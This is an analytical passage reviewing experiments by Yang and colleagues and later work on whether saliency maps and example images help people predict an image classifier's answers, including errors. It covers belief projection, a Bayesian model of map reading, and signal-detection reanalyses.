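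The masking method behind the saliency maps also fits the framework, with a mask as the explanation and the classifier itself, given the masked picture, as the learner. Yang and colleagues averaged the masks instead of showing the single best one. They explain that in a photograph with seven goldfish, a mask that reveals any one fish may be enough for the label "goldfish", but the average reveals all seven. The helpful examples were chosen using a stand-in for the viewer, but the maps were calculated without accounting for how a person would read them.

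### Three ideal agents

Yang and colleagues compare participants with a random agent, a projecting agent who always knows the correct label, and a perfect agent who always knows what the AI will answer. The lower rows of the table give the results for two groups of participants, both of which saw real category names. The control group (76 people) had no examples or maps, and the full-explanation group (66 people) had helpful examples and maps.

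| | Fidelity | Sensitivity (AI right) | Specificity (AI wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Perfect agent | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Projecting agent | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Control group | 49.8% | 85.3% | 32.5% |
| Full-explanation group | 55.0% | 78.9% | 44.0% |

Participants in the control group chose the correct label for 85% of the pictures that the AI got right and for 67% of those it got wrong, so they missed most of its errors. These rates rule out random guessing, even though the group's fidelity was about what guessing would produce. Of the three agents, these participants most resemble the projecting agent.

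Participants' specificity was still 32.5%, not 0%. Part of the gap must come from participants who didn't know the correct label, since many pairs were as hard to tell apart as the two terriers. But if participants had only ever projected, and had recognised the pictures equally well whether the AI was right or wrong, their sensitivity would have equalled their own accuracy, about 85%, and their specificity would have been the remaining 15%. The actual specificity was more than twice that. Perhaps the pictures that misled the AI were also harder for people, or perhaps participants took the warning about mistakes seriously and sometimes predicted the label they thought was wrong. Without the participants' own labels, it is hard to tell which.

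Full explanations raised specificity by 11.4 percentage points and lowered sensitivity by 6.4. The experiment used 150 trials, with 100 AI errors and 50 correct answers, so this amounts to about 11 more errors predicted and 3 fewer correct answers predicted. Overall fidelity rose by about 5 points, but that gain depends heavily on the choice of trials. If the changes in sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, explanations would improve fidelity only for an AI that is wrong more than about 36% of the time, since 11.4 × 0.36 is about equal to 6.4 × 0.64. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, fidelity would fall by between 4 and 5 points, though people might respond differently to a more accurate AI.

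Results also varied much more among people with full explanations than in the control group, where most individuals clustered at high sensitivity and low specificity. Only some of those given full explanations seem to have made good use of the extra material.

The full-explanation group saw saliency maps and helpful examples together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Either the maps or the examples could have produced the gain on errors or the loss on correct answers.

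### The maps on their own

Yang and colleagues fitted regressions to the data from all 631 participants to estimate how much showing maps changed the odds of a correct prediction. The regressions controlled for whether there were examples, whether the category names were real, how familiar the pair was, and how accurate the AI generally was on the category it had chosen. They analysed the AI's errors and its correct answers separately.

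Maps raised the log-odds of a correct prediction by 0.43 when the AI was wrong and lowered them by 0.56 when it was right. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so maps multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by $e^{0.43}$, or about 1.54, in the first case and by $e^{-0.56}$, or about 0.57, in the second. The following figures illustrate these effects by applying the coefficients to the control group's scores.

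| | Control group | With the map coefficient added |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (specificity) | 32.5% | about 43% |
| AI right (sensitivity) | 85.3% | about 77% |

The loss is larger than the gain when measured in log-odds but smaller when measured in percentage points, because a given change in log-odds moves a probability less when that probability is close to 0 or 1.

These figures are close to the full-explanation group's 44.0% and 78.9%, so the maps seem to account for nearly all of the improvement on errors in the comparison above, and the helpful examples for very little. This is only approximate, because the map coefficients are averages over people who saw a map alone, people who saw maps with examples, and people who had to choose between "Category A" and "Category B".

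The form of the map made little difference. When the AI was wrong, Yang and colleagues found a coefficient of +0.43 for both blurred and coloured maps. When it was right, the coefficients were −0.49 for blur and −0.62 for colour. The blurred maps did slightly less damage, even though blurring hides detail that the colours leave visible. If the effect came from people being unable to see the picture properly, the blurred maps should have done more damage.

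The paper also reports that participants chose the correct label less often with maps, by 0.43 when the AI was wrong and by 0.56 when it was right. Yang and colleagues call this a drop in "first-order accuracy", but participants were still only predicting the AI's answer. The numbers match the earlier ones because there were only two options, so predicting the AI's answer meant rejecting the correct label when the AI was wrong and choosing it when the AI was right. These are the same results in another form and add no evidence about what participants believed the pictures showed.

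Yang and colleagues suggest that a map could expose an error by marking something irrelevant to both categories, or something both categories share, such as the thin metal strips found in electric fans and in buckles. To notice the error, the participant has to know the categories well enough to see that the marked region is a poor guide. Before running the analysis, the researchers therefore expected maps to help most with familiar categories.

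### The familiarity test

A person who projects her own answer onto the AI will do so most confidently when she finds the picture easy. Projection can therefore be detected without using participants' own labels. If people project, they should be better at predicting the AI's correct answers, and worse at predicting its errors, for pairs of categories they know well. Almost anyone can recognise a barn, so the AI's error on the barn should be hard to predict. Someone who knows nothing about terriers is more likely to predict the AI's wrong answer about a Yorkshire terrier, because she has no firm view to project.

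Going from a familiarity score of 0 to a score of 1 tripled the odds of a correct prediction when the AI was right (a change of +1.10 in log-odds) and cut them by 60% when it was wrong (a change of −0.92).

If maps help people distinguish the AI's answer from their own, familiarity should matter less when maps are present. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding an interaction term to the regressions, which measures how much the effect of familiarity changes when there is a map. The effect changed by −0.51 when the AI was right and by +0.70 when it was wrong, and both changes moved it closer to zero.

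The figures of +1.10 and −0.92 are averages over everyone, including the 412 people who saw maps, so one can't simply add the changes to them. But the group sizes allow a rough estimate of each group's effect. If +1.10 is the weighted average of the effects for the 412 people with maps and the 219 without, and these differ by 0.51, they must be about +0.9 and +1.4 respectively. The same calculation works for the AI's errors.

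| Effect of familiarity (log-odds) | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all participants | +1.10 | −0.92 |
| Change when maps are present | −0.51 | +0.70 |
| Without maps (reconstructed) | about +1.4 | about −1.4 |
| With maps (reconstructed) | about +0.9 | about −0.7 |

On this estimate, the odds that someone without a map predicts an AI error are about a quarter as high on a fully familiar pair as on a fully unfamiliar one. With a map, they are about half as high. So maps roughly halved the effect of familiarity on predicting errors. People with maps still did worse on errors involving things they knew well, as one would expect if they were still projecting to some extent.

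Yang and colleagues consider this their most compelling evidence that explanations weaken projection, and it is more informative than the overall effect of the maps. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose, but both would have happened if the maps had simply led everyone to answer a little more randomly, because the control group's scores lay on either side of 50%. The familiarity test also shows where the change occurred. When the AI was wrong, maps helped more on the pairs that people found easy. However, random answering would weaken the effect of familiarity too, because random answers don't depend on it, so the test makes that explanation less natural without ruling it out.

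### Maps compared with examples

Example pictures, averaged over helpful and random sets, had no significant effect on predictions, whether the AI was right (−0.13) or wrong (+0.02). Helpful examples did better than random ones when the AI was right (+0.77), but not significantly better when it was wrong (+0.06).

| Effect on predicting the AI (log-odds) | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maps against no maps | −0.56 | +0.43 |
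| Any examples against none | −0.13 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Helpful against random examples | +0.77 | +0.06 (not significant) |

Helpful examples did better than random ones partly because many of the random ones pointed away from the AI's answer. A more detailed analysis used each set's simulated explainee fidelity, which is how strongly the examples favoured the AI's answer according to the learner model. When the AI was right, participants predicted it better the higher this fidelity was (+0.77 again). When the AI was wrong, fidelity made no difference (−0.01). Four well-chosen pictures can help someone see that a dog is a silky terrier, but they don't seem to help her predict that the AI will mistake a barn for a flagpole. Yang and colleagues say that incorrect judgements are harder to teach, at least in this setting.

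These results bear on the paper's main claim, that Bayesian Teaching weakens belief projection. Projection makes people's predictions worse when the AI is wrong, and in those cases the examples selected with the learner model had no measurable effect. The saliency maps did help people predict errors, and they came from what is essentially an existing masking method. That method can be described as a case of Bayesian Teaching, but the evidence that it helps people predict errors doesn't depend on describing it that way.

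Examples also weakened the effect of familiarity, by 1.01 when the AI was right (about twice the figure for maps) and by 0.33 when it was wrong. If a weaker effect of familiarity meant that people had separated the AI's judgement from their own, then examples would have helped them do this more than maps did when the AI was right. But in those cases, examples improved predictions on unfamiliar pairs and made them worse on familiar ones. Yang and colleagues instead propose that the pictures gave participants a working idea of categories they had known little about. A person who can't tell the terriers apart looks at two pictures of each breed, forms a view about the dog in front of her, and predicts that the AI will agree.

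That is still projection, and it works because she now has a better answer to project. So familiarity can matter less either because people learn about the unfamiliar categories or because they stop using their own answer to predict the AI on familiar ones. The interaction coefficient can look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking which pairs the explanation affected. For maps, the improvement on errors was larger on familiar pairs, where participants had little to learn about the categories.

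In a smaller study, Yang and colleagues showed 74 participants a picture with its category and two pairs of examples, and asked which pair had influenced the AI's classification more. Participants chose the helpful pair over a random one 53% of the time, and over a pair that was misleading according to the learner model 64% of the time. Both figures are reliably above one half, though the first is only slightly above. The preference was stronger for unfamiliar categories, which fits the idea that people use examples to learn what a category looks like.

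Using the learner model as a stand-in for people also needs some support. Yang and colleagues point out that when the AI was right, participants without explanations predicted its answer better for categories on which it was generally accurate. They take this as a sign that people and the network find the same categories difficult. When the AI was wrong, these participants also predicted its answer better if that answer was a category on which it was usually accurate. When the AI wrongly gives a label it normally gets right, the picture may contain something that resembles that category, and people may see the resemblance too. If so, the control group predicted some of the AI's errors correctly because they saw the picture much as the AI did.

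### How Yang and colleagues interpret the results

Yang and colleagues propose that people use their own label as a first guess at the AI's, and that a saliency map gives them evidence for changing that guess. They conclude that maps help participants see the AI as "an agent with distinct beliefs that may conflict with their own".

The argument is most persuasive for familiar pictures that the AI got wrong. A participant who sees the weathervane marked in red has no reason to stop believing that the building is a barn. If the map changes her answer from "barn" to "flagpole", it has presumably changed her view of the AI. On the AI's errors, the maps had a larger effect on familiar pairs than on unfamiliar ones. If they had confused people about the pictures themselves, the effect should have been largest on unfamiliar pairs, where people were less sure of the category.

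The loss on correct answers also fits this account. Someone who no longer assumes that the AI agrees with her will sometimes expect a disagreement that doesn't occur, and this should happen mostly with pictures she would otherwise have been confident about. As this predicts, familiarity helped less with the AI's correct answers when maps were present. The account doesn't require participants to have become worse at recognising what the pictures showed.

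Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues make the weaker claim that maps encourage people to consider that the AI might be mistaken. This could be true even if the stronger claim were false, because a participant could consider that possibility without any idea what the AI had responded to.

The stronger claim requires that people have some way to predict the AI's answer from a saliency map. In presenting their later work, Yang and colleagues proposed that people compare the map with the explanation they would have given themselves. Asked to justify the label "barn", a participant would probably point to the walls and the roof. If the map marks the weathervane instead, she takes the mismatch as a sign that the AI may not have answered "barn".

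## A formal model of how people read a saliency map

In 2021, Yang and colleagues modelled the viewer with a neural network that had no bias towards the viewer's own answer, and its predictions correlated only weakly with participants' choices. In 2022, they replaced it with a formula that includes this bias and has one adjustable number. In the formula, a person starts from the answer she would expect without a map. She then compares the map on the screen with the one she would have drawn for each label, and shifts towards the label whose imagined map is closer to the real one.

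### From two drawings to a prediction

In their main example, people had to predict whether the AI had answered "toaster" or "quill" for a picture. Without a map, most people predicted "toaster". The AI had answered "quill", and seeing the map led most people to predict that.

Write $x$ for the picture, $c$ for a label and $e$ for the saliency map on the screen. The theory uses Bayes' rule to give the probability that a person will predict the label $c$:

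$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

The prior, $P(c \mid x)$, is what she expects before she sees a map, and belief projection enters the model through this term. The likelihood, $p(e \mid c, x)$, is how readily she would have given this map herself as an explanation for the label $c$. The sum runs over both available labels so that the two probabilities add up to 1.

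The likelihood depends on how similar the map is to $e^P_c$, the map that people would draw for the label $c$:

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\left[-\lambda\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{sim}(e, e^P_c)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets how steeply the likelihood falls as the two maps diverge. $\lambda$ is the only number that the researchers adjust to fit the data. If it is close to zero, the map makes almost no difference. The exponential curve comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found in 1987 that people's tendency to treat one thing like another falls roughly exponentially as the two seem less alike.

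For the similarity itself, Yang and colleagues use the cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(e, e^P_c) = \frac{\sum_i e_i \, e^P_{c,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e^P_{c,i})^2}}$$

Here $e_i$ is the value of the map at pixel $i$, and $e^P_{c,i}$ is the value of the drawn map at the same pixel. The numerator is large when both maps have high values in the same places. The denominator corrects for how much each map marks overall. Before the calculation, the researchers rescale every map so that its lowest pixel value is 0 and its highest is 1.

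In a made-up example, a picture has four regions of equal size and shows a toaster whose cable curves across the worktop a little like a feather.

| | Toaster's body | Cable | Worktop | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map on the screen | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| What people would draw for "toaster" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What people would draw for "quill" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The square root for the map on the screen is √(0.4² + 1² + 0.6²), or about 1.23, and for each drawing it is 1. The similarity is therefore 0.4/1.23, about 0.3, for "toaster" and 1/1.23, about 0.8, for "quill". Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that 80% of people expect "toaster" without a map and that $\lambda$ is 5.

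| | "Toaster" | "Quill" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Similarity | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| exp[−5 × (1 − similarity)] | 0.030 | 0.368 |
| Prior times the row above | 0.024 | 0.074 |
| Probability after seeing the map | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The table leaves out the $\lambda$ in front of the exponential because it is the same for both labels and cancels. More of the formula cancels if one writes it as odds:

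$$\frac{P(\text{quill} \mid e, x)}{P(\text{toaster} \mid e, x)} = \frac{P(\text{quill} \mid x)}{P(\text{toaster} \mid x)} \times e^{\lambda\,(\mathrm{sim}_{\text{quill}} - \mathrm{sim}_{\text{toaster}})}$$

(The $e$ on the right is the number 2.718, not the map.) The odds of "quill" start at 0.25, and the map multiplies them by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, which brings them to about 3 to 1. Only the difference between the two similarities matters. With these numbers, a difference of 0.28 would be enough to move someone from 80% "toaster" to an even split.

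### Maps that mislead

By the same calculation, a map can lead people away from a correct prediction. Suppose the AI labels another picture of a toaster correctly, but mostly because of the worktop and the cable lying on it. Its map has a similarity of 0.4 to what people would draw for "toaster" and 0.6 to what they would draw for "quill". The odds of "quill" rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × $e^{1}$, or about 0.68, a probability of about 40%. Without the map, 80% of people would predict the AI's answer, but only 60% would with it. Yang and colleagues expected this to happen sometimes, since an AI can respond to strange features even when it is right.

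A map can also match neither drawing. If it marks only the wall, both similarities are close to zero, so their difference is too, and the formula predicts no change. This is odd, because the 2021 paper suggested that a map could expose an error by marking something irrelevant to both categories. Someone who sees the wall marked in bright red may well conclude that the AI has gone wrong and switch to "quill". In the formula, she moves toward the other label only if the map looks more like the explanation for that label than the one for her own.

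The barn photograph fits the formula better. Most people asked to justify "flagpole" would probably circle the weathervane, so a map centred on the weathervane counts in favour of "flagpole".

### Measuring the prior and the drawings

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues needed a prior and two drawn maps for each picture. They used 30 of the 200 categories in Natural Adversarial ImageNet, a collection of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. They chose the 30 to cover the full range of accuracy of the AI, an ordinary ResNet-50. For each category, they selected one picture that the AI had classified correctly and two that it had classified wrongly, one of those two from the adversarial collection. They dropped one picture because they had found no good examples for it in an earlier version of the experiment. That left 89 pictures, 30 classified correctly and 59 wrongly.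 As in 2021, one of the two options was always the correct label.

A control group of 41 people predicted the AI's answers without maps, and another 46 people did so with maps. For each picture, the prior for a label was the share of the control group that chose it.

This is a practical choice, but it treats the share of a group that gave an answer as one person's degree of belief in it. If everyone in the control group had been 80% sure of "toaster" and had given the answer they thought more likely, all of them would have chosen "toaster" and the measured prior would have been 100%. Measuring the prior this way also means that a good fit does not confirm belief projection, because the formula would start from people's expectation of "toaster" whatever had caused it.

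Other participants drew the maps. They saw a blurred version of each picture and enclosed regions of it, and the researchers averaged their drawings. The 65 people who drew for the correct label had to enclose the named object, while the 72 who drew for the other label had to enclose the regions they believed the robot had attended to when it decided that the picture contained the named category.

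This difference is partly justified, since nobody can outline a quill in a picture that doesn't contain one. But the theory holds that people compare a map with explanations they themselves would give, whereas the drawings for the wrong label are guesses about a robot. The drawings for the correct label are closer to plain outlines, and a person might not justify "toaster" by outlining the whole toaster.

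The drawings also came from a heavily filtered sample. Yang and colleagues excluded people whose drawings were far from the group average, because they reasoned that inattentive people deviate from the consensus. They dropped 95 of 160 people from the group that drew the correct label and 8 of 80 from the other. The threshold they had set in advance would have excluded 82% and 65% of these groups, so they relaxed it after collecting the data. The results were nearly the same with either threshold. Still, someone with a sincere but unusual view of what makes something a toaster would have had a good chance of being excluded.

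The researchers excluded people who finished the prediction task in under three minutes without maps or under five minutes with them. The control group therefore kept some hasty participants who would have been excluded from the map group. Random answers would have raised the control group's fidelity on errors towards 50%, so the different cutoffs probably didn't cause the gain from maps.

### What people predicted

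Yang and colleagues registered their hypotheses, models and tests before collecting the data, and the results supported all six hypotheses. Without maps, 73% of responses predicted that the AI would choose the correct label, but it had done so on only 34% of the pictures. As in the earlier experiment, this fits both belief projection and a simple belief that the AI is accurate.

The researchers averaged fidelity for each picture and fitted a regression. Maps raised fidelity by 0.14 when the AI was wrong. The interaction term was −0.17, so the effect of maps was 0.17 lower when the AI was right, and they reduced fidelity by 0.03 in those cases. The last column gives the model's predictions for the group with maps.

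| | Without maps | With maps | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (59 pictures) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| AI right (30 pictures) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The gain on errors is about 14 points, similar to the 2021 result. The loss on correct answers is 3 points, smaller than in 2021, with a 95% margin of about 8 points either way based on the published standard errors, so there may have been no loss. Even with maps, people predicted the AI's errors slightly less often than a coin flip would have.

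Fidelity rose by an average of 8 points across the 89 pictures, with a standard deviation of 17, but fell on 33 of them. Yang and colleagues attribute the falls to poor maps, some of which were diffuse. But some of the falls are probably noise, because with fewer than 50 people in each group, a 10-point gap on a single picture can easily arise by chance.

The model's predictions in the table are more impressive than they may look, because the formula predicts a clear gain on errors and almost no loss on correct answers without using any information about whether the AI was right. So when the AI was wrong, its map must usually have looked more like the drawings for the wrong label than one would expect from the prior alone.

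Across the 89 pictures, the rank correlation between the model's fidelity and the participants' was 0.86. Yang and colleagues had not planned this test, and they don't report the correlation for the prior alone. A rough calculation from their published averages and standard deviations gives about 0.8 for the prior. People who find a picture easy without a map mostly give the same answer with one. Fidelity also differs so much between the AI's errors and its correct answers that any model with the right prior will correlate well. Most of the 0.86 therefore probably comes from the control group's answers rather than from the theory of how people read maps.

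### What the reduced models leave out

The researchers also compared the full model with three reduced versions. They fitted $\lambda$ to 88 of the pictures, predicted the share of people who would choose each label for the remaining one, and repeated this until each picture had been left out once. The table shows how much larger each reduced model's average squared error was than the full model's.

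| Model | What changes | Extra squared error (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior only | The map has no effect | 0.014 (0.004 to 0.024) |
| L1 norm | The sum of pixel-by-pixel differences replaces the cosine similarity | 0.005 (0.001 to 0.010) |
| Beta distribution | A closer match no longer always counts for more | 0.015 (0.005 to 0.025) |

The prior-only model predicts that people with maps will answer exactly as people without them do, so its squared error is the average squared difference between the two groups, about 0.035. The full model's squared error is 0.014 lower, at about 0.021. This reduces the typical miss on a picture from 19 percentage points to about 15, a real but modest improvement.

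The L1 norm model is meant to show that people compare maps in a psychologically natural way. Both it and cosine similarity compare the maps pixel by pixel, although Yang and colleagues describe cosine similarity as comparing features and argue that single pixels are too fine-grained to mean anything to a viewer. They also rescaled the maps differently for the L1 norm, so that each map's pixels added up to 1, which may account for some of the gap between the two models. The L1 norm model still achieved roughly two thirds of the improvement over the prior.

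The Beta model replaces the exponential curve with one that is symmetrical around a similarity of 0.5:

$$p(e \mid c, x) \propto \mathrm{sim}^{\lambda-1}\,(1-\mathrm{sim})^{\lambda-1}$$

With $\lambda = 2$, the toaster example gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for "toaster" and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for "quill". Although the map closely resembles a drawing of the quill, it now counts slightly in favour of "toaster", and the probability of "quill" drops from 20% to 16%. With $\lambda = 1$ the curve is flat and this model becomes the prior-only model. The two models had almost the same error. This model's failure supports the idea that a closer match counts for more. It is only weak evidence that the curve is exponential, because the researchers didn't try another curve that rises steadily with similarity.

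None of the three is a model in which maps simply add doubt or pull answers towards chance. Such a model would have been a harder test than one that ignores maps, because it could reproduce the average change in people's answers. The share of responses that expected the correct label fell from 73% to about 63% when people saw maps. A rule that subtracts these 10 points on every picture, whatever the map marks, would reduce the squared error by about 0.011, a rough figure based on rounded averages, compared with 0.014 for the full model. The rule would do worse on the AI's correct answers, where it predicts a loss of 10 points instead of 3. Still, the advantage of comparing maps with drawings could be much smaller than the comparison with the prior suggests.

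Yang and colleagues hope their theory will reduce the need for user studies by predicting which maps are likely to help. For now, the theory requires a control group and two sets of drawings for every picture, which is almost as much work as showing people the maps. They acknowledge this and suggest that a program might learn to approximate the drawings.

### How people reason from feature scores

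Later work has modelled other parts of the process. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) divide understanding an explanation into perceiving it, grasping its content and interpreting it using knowledge of the subject. They tested heat maps in different colours on 455 people. Performance was similar across the colour schemes, but people with visual impairments reported different levels of confidence and effort, and a scheme designed for accessibility sometimes widened the gap. The toaster formula leaves out perception and assumes that the viewer takes in every pixel of the map at its true value.

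*CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied how people use an explanation to make a prediction. It used tables of data instead of pictures. In one task, participants saw five measurements of a wine, such as its alcohol content and acidity, and predicted whether an AI had labelled it "Type 1" or "Type 2". Some saw importance scores, which show how much each measurement mattered. Others saw attribution scores, which also show which label each measurement favoured.

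In a first study, 20 students thought aloud while they did this. Rawshan and colleagues identified four strategies the students used and turned each into a small model of memory and choice. They then fitted the models to the answers of 335 people recruited online, who had practised on ten cases with feedback in each of two sessions. The shares below are for people who could see importance scores, and the ranges cover three datasets.

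| Strategy | What the person does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution sum | Works out which label each measurement favours and adds up the scores | 37–39% |
| Sensitive features | Watches a few measurements that seem to matter in general, recalls similar cases and ignores the scores | 22–35% |
| Salient features | Takes the measurements with the highest scores in this case and recalls cases with similar values | 18–37% |
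| Importance categorization | Treats the pattern of scores itself as a sign of the label | 3–7% |

Rawshan and colleagues also included random guessing, which best described 14.2% of participants. When people saw attribution scores, the only strategy the researchers detected was adding them up. This worked well. On the forest data, prediction fidelity was 95% with attribution scores, 62% with importance scores and 58% without any explanation. But someone who adds up signed scores can nearly read off the AI's answer, so 95% fidelity may not show much understanding of the AI.

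Saliency maps like those of the barn and the toaster are closer to importance scores, because they don't show which of the two labels a region favours. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that this may make methods that discard negative evidence, such as Grad-CAM, harder to interpret.

They report that CoAX fits people's answers better than three standard machine-learning models: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour model and a small neural network. The table compares CoAX with the best of the three in each condition. The negative log-likelihood measures how improbable people's answers are under a model, and a coin flip scores 0.69. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) also penalises a model for each adjustable parameter. Lower scores are better on both measures.

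| Explanation | Log-likelihood score: CoAX | Best alternative | BIC: CoAX | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.58 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Importance scores | 0.38 | 0.59 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Attribution scores | 0.31 | 0.43 | 25.7 | 21.3 |

CoAX has the better log-likelihood in every condition. After the penalty for parameters is applied, it leads only slightly in the first two conditions, and the small neural network does clearly better with attribution scores, although the paper marks CoAX as the best there too. Rawshan and colleagues chose a strategy for each session based on only 18 answers, so they may have assigned some people the wrong one.

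None of the four strategies involves comparing the AI's explanation with one's own. This is only weak evidence against Yang and colleagues, because participants had little of their own to compare. Rawshan and colleagues had removed meaningful labels such as "low quality" and picked subjects most people know little about. A participant with no idea what makes a wine "Type 1" has no answer to project or explanation to imagine. Participants also received feedback during practice, so they could learn from the AI's past answers, while people in the toaster experiment had only their own idea of toasters and quills.

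The closest match is importance categorization, in which a person asks whether the pattern of scores looks like the patterns that usually go with a label. In CoAX she gets those patterns from earlier cases, while in the toaster experiment she would get them from her own imagination. Importance categorization was the rarest strategy. Similarity falls off exponentially in both models, but in CoAX it is mostly the similarity between the present case and remembered ones.

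CoAX raises a more serious difficulty for the comparison theory, which is that people differ in what they do. Between a fifth and a third of those given importance scores seem to have ignored them, but the formula assumes that everyone reads the map in the same way and with the same $\lambda$. The averages could look much the same if half of the viewers had ignored the map and the other half had followed it closely. Yang and colleagues fitted only averages and didn't ask anyone to think aloud, so their results show that people answer roughly as if they compared maps, but don't show that anyone actually compared them.

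Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, extend this approach to explanations that describe the whole AI, either as a list of weights or as a decision tree. They find that people choose between careful calculation and quicker estimates, and model this choice as a trade-off between accuracy and time. Their model also assumes that people answer at random 5% of the time because of slips, with or without an explanation. The formula for the toaster has no term for random answers, so if a map confused some viewers into guessing, it could account for the change in their answers only as an effect of similarity.

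## Do the maps separate two judgements or only raise doubt about the AI?

In both experiments, people who saw maps predicted more of the AI's errors. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that maps help people tell their own judgement from the AI's. But maps might also have this effect by making people more likely to say that the AI is wrong, whatever the picture, or by making them answer more at random.

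Suppose the participant with the barn photograph sees the weathervane marked in red and concludes that the AI probably answered "flagpole". She has then learned something about this particular answer from the map. If the map only makes her doubt the AI, she may also say "flagpole", but she will be just as likely to expect an error on the next picture, which the AI got right.

| Explanation | Telling the AI's errors from its correct answers | Readiness to predict an error | Effect of familiarity |
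|---|---|---|---|
| People tell the two judgements apart | Improves | May rise | Weakens |
| People are readier to say the AI errs | Stays the same | Rises | Stays the same |
| People answer more at random | Gets worse | Moves towards half of all trials | Weakens |

The calculations below apply standard formulas to the published averages. Yang and colleagues did not make these calculations, and analysing each person's answers would be more reliable.

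### Discrimination and doubt

Signal detection theory separates people's ability to distinguish two kinds of case (discrimination) from their tendency to favour one answer. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) used it to check a training session on spotting AI-generated images. Analysts' discrimination rose by 0.36, while their tendency to favour "AI" hardly changed. The training had therefore taught them to tell the images apart, even though it had shown them 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which might have taught them just to say "AI" more often.

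For the barn experiment, treat "the AI will be right" as the response, which a participant gives by choosing the correct label. The hit rate $H$ is how often she does this when the AI is right, so it equals her sensitivity. The false-alarm rate $F$ is how often she does it when the AI is wrong, which is 100% minus her specificity. Discrimination, written $d'$, and the criterion, $c$, are then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

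where $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The theory assumes that each picture gives her some impression of how likely the AI is to be right. $d'$ is the distance between her average impression when it is right and when it is wrong, and $c$ is how strong the impression must be before she says "right". A negative $c$ means that she leans towards "right", and a rise in $c$ means more doubt.

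| | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, control group | 85.3% | 67.5% | 0.60 | −0.75 |
| 2021, full explanations | 78.9% | 56.0% | 0.65 | −0.48 |
| 2022, without maps | 86% | 67% | 0.64 | −0.76 |
| 2022, with maps | 83% | 53% | 0.88 | −0.51 |

In 2021 the criterion shifted a good deal, but discrimination barely changed. This is almost the reverse of the analysts' results, and it favours the view that the maps only raise general doubt about the AI.

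The full-explanation group also saw helpful examples, but the regression estimates for maps alone show the same pattern. Maps lowered the log-odds of people predicting that the AI would be right by 0.56 when it was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. If maps had helped people discriminate, the fall would have been larger when the AI was wrong. The net change in discrimination was −0.13, with a margin of about 0.15 either way based on the published standard errors. Maps alone therefore left discrimination about the same or made it slightly worse.

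The 2022 experiment supports the maps more. The criterion moved about as much as in 2021, but $d'$ also rose by 0.24. This rise is uncertain because it depends on only 30 pictures that the AI got right. Sensitivity fell by 3 points on those pictures, but a true fall of 8 points is within the margin of error, and $d'$ would then have risen only to 0.70. The change in $d'$ between the 2021 groups has a margin of error of roughly 0.27, so the two experiments don't clearly contradict each other.

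They may also differ because the 2021 maps came from a slightly different network than the AI's answers. That network might have labelled the barn photograph correctly, and the program would still have produced a map for "flagpole" from whatever small probability the network gave that label. In 2022, Yang and colleagues seem to have used one network for both the maps and the answers. If people do use maps to learn about the AI, they should discriminate better when the maps come from the network that gave the answers, as they did in 2022. But the pictures and participants also differed, so this is only a guess.

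Averages can also understate discrimination when people differ in how readily they doubt. Suppose two people have a $d'$ of 1, but one has a criterion of −1 and the other +1. Their average hit rate is 62% and their average false-alarm rate is 38%, which gives a $d'$ of only 0.62. Results varied more among people with full explanations than among controls, so averaging probably lowered the 0.65 for full explanations more than the 0.60 for controls. Computing $d'$ for each participant would show whether it did.

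Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used the same theory to study whether people follow an AI's advice when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. In 16 conditions where the AI also gave an explanation, mostly for judgements about text, they found no clear overall pattern in either discrimination or criterion.

### An AI that is usually wrong rewards doubt

Overall prediction fidelity rose in both experiments, but it is hard to tell why from this measure alone. The AI was wrong on about two thirds of the pictures, so anything that made participants more doubtful, even something unrelated to the maps, could have raised their scores. In 2021, a participant who knew every correct label and always picked the other one would have had a fidelity of 67%, well above the full-explanation group's 55%, without understanding anything about the AI.

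The next table applies the measured sensitivity and specificity to AIs of different accuracy. The 77% row uses the average accuracy of the AI systems in ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. The datasets cover tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes.

| AI right on | 2021, control | 2021, full explanations | 2022, no maps | 2022, maps | Always choosing the correct label |
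|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 61% | 60% | 65% | 50% |
| 64% | 66% | 66% | 67% | 70% | 64% |
| 77% | 73% | 71% | 74% | 75% | 77% |
| 90% | 80% | 75% | 81% | 79% | 90% |

Explanations start to lower fidelity at about 64% accuracy with the 2021 figures and about 82% with the 2022 figures. If the AI is right nine times in ten, anyone who can recognise the pictures would do better to ignore the maps and predict the correct label every time.

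These projections assume that people would doubt an accurate AI as readily as they doubted this one. That may be untrue if people can see how often the AI is right.

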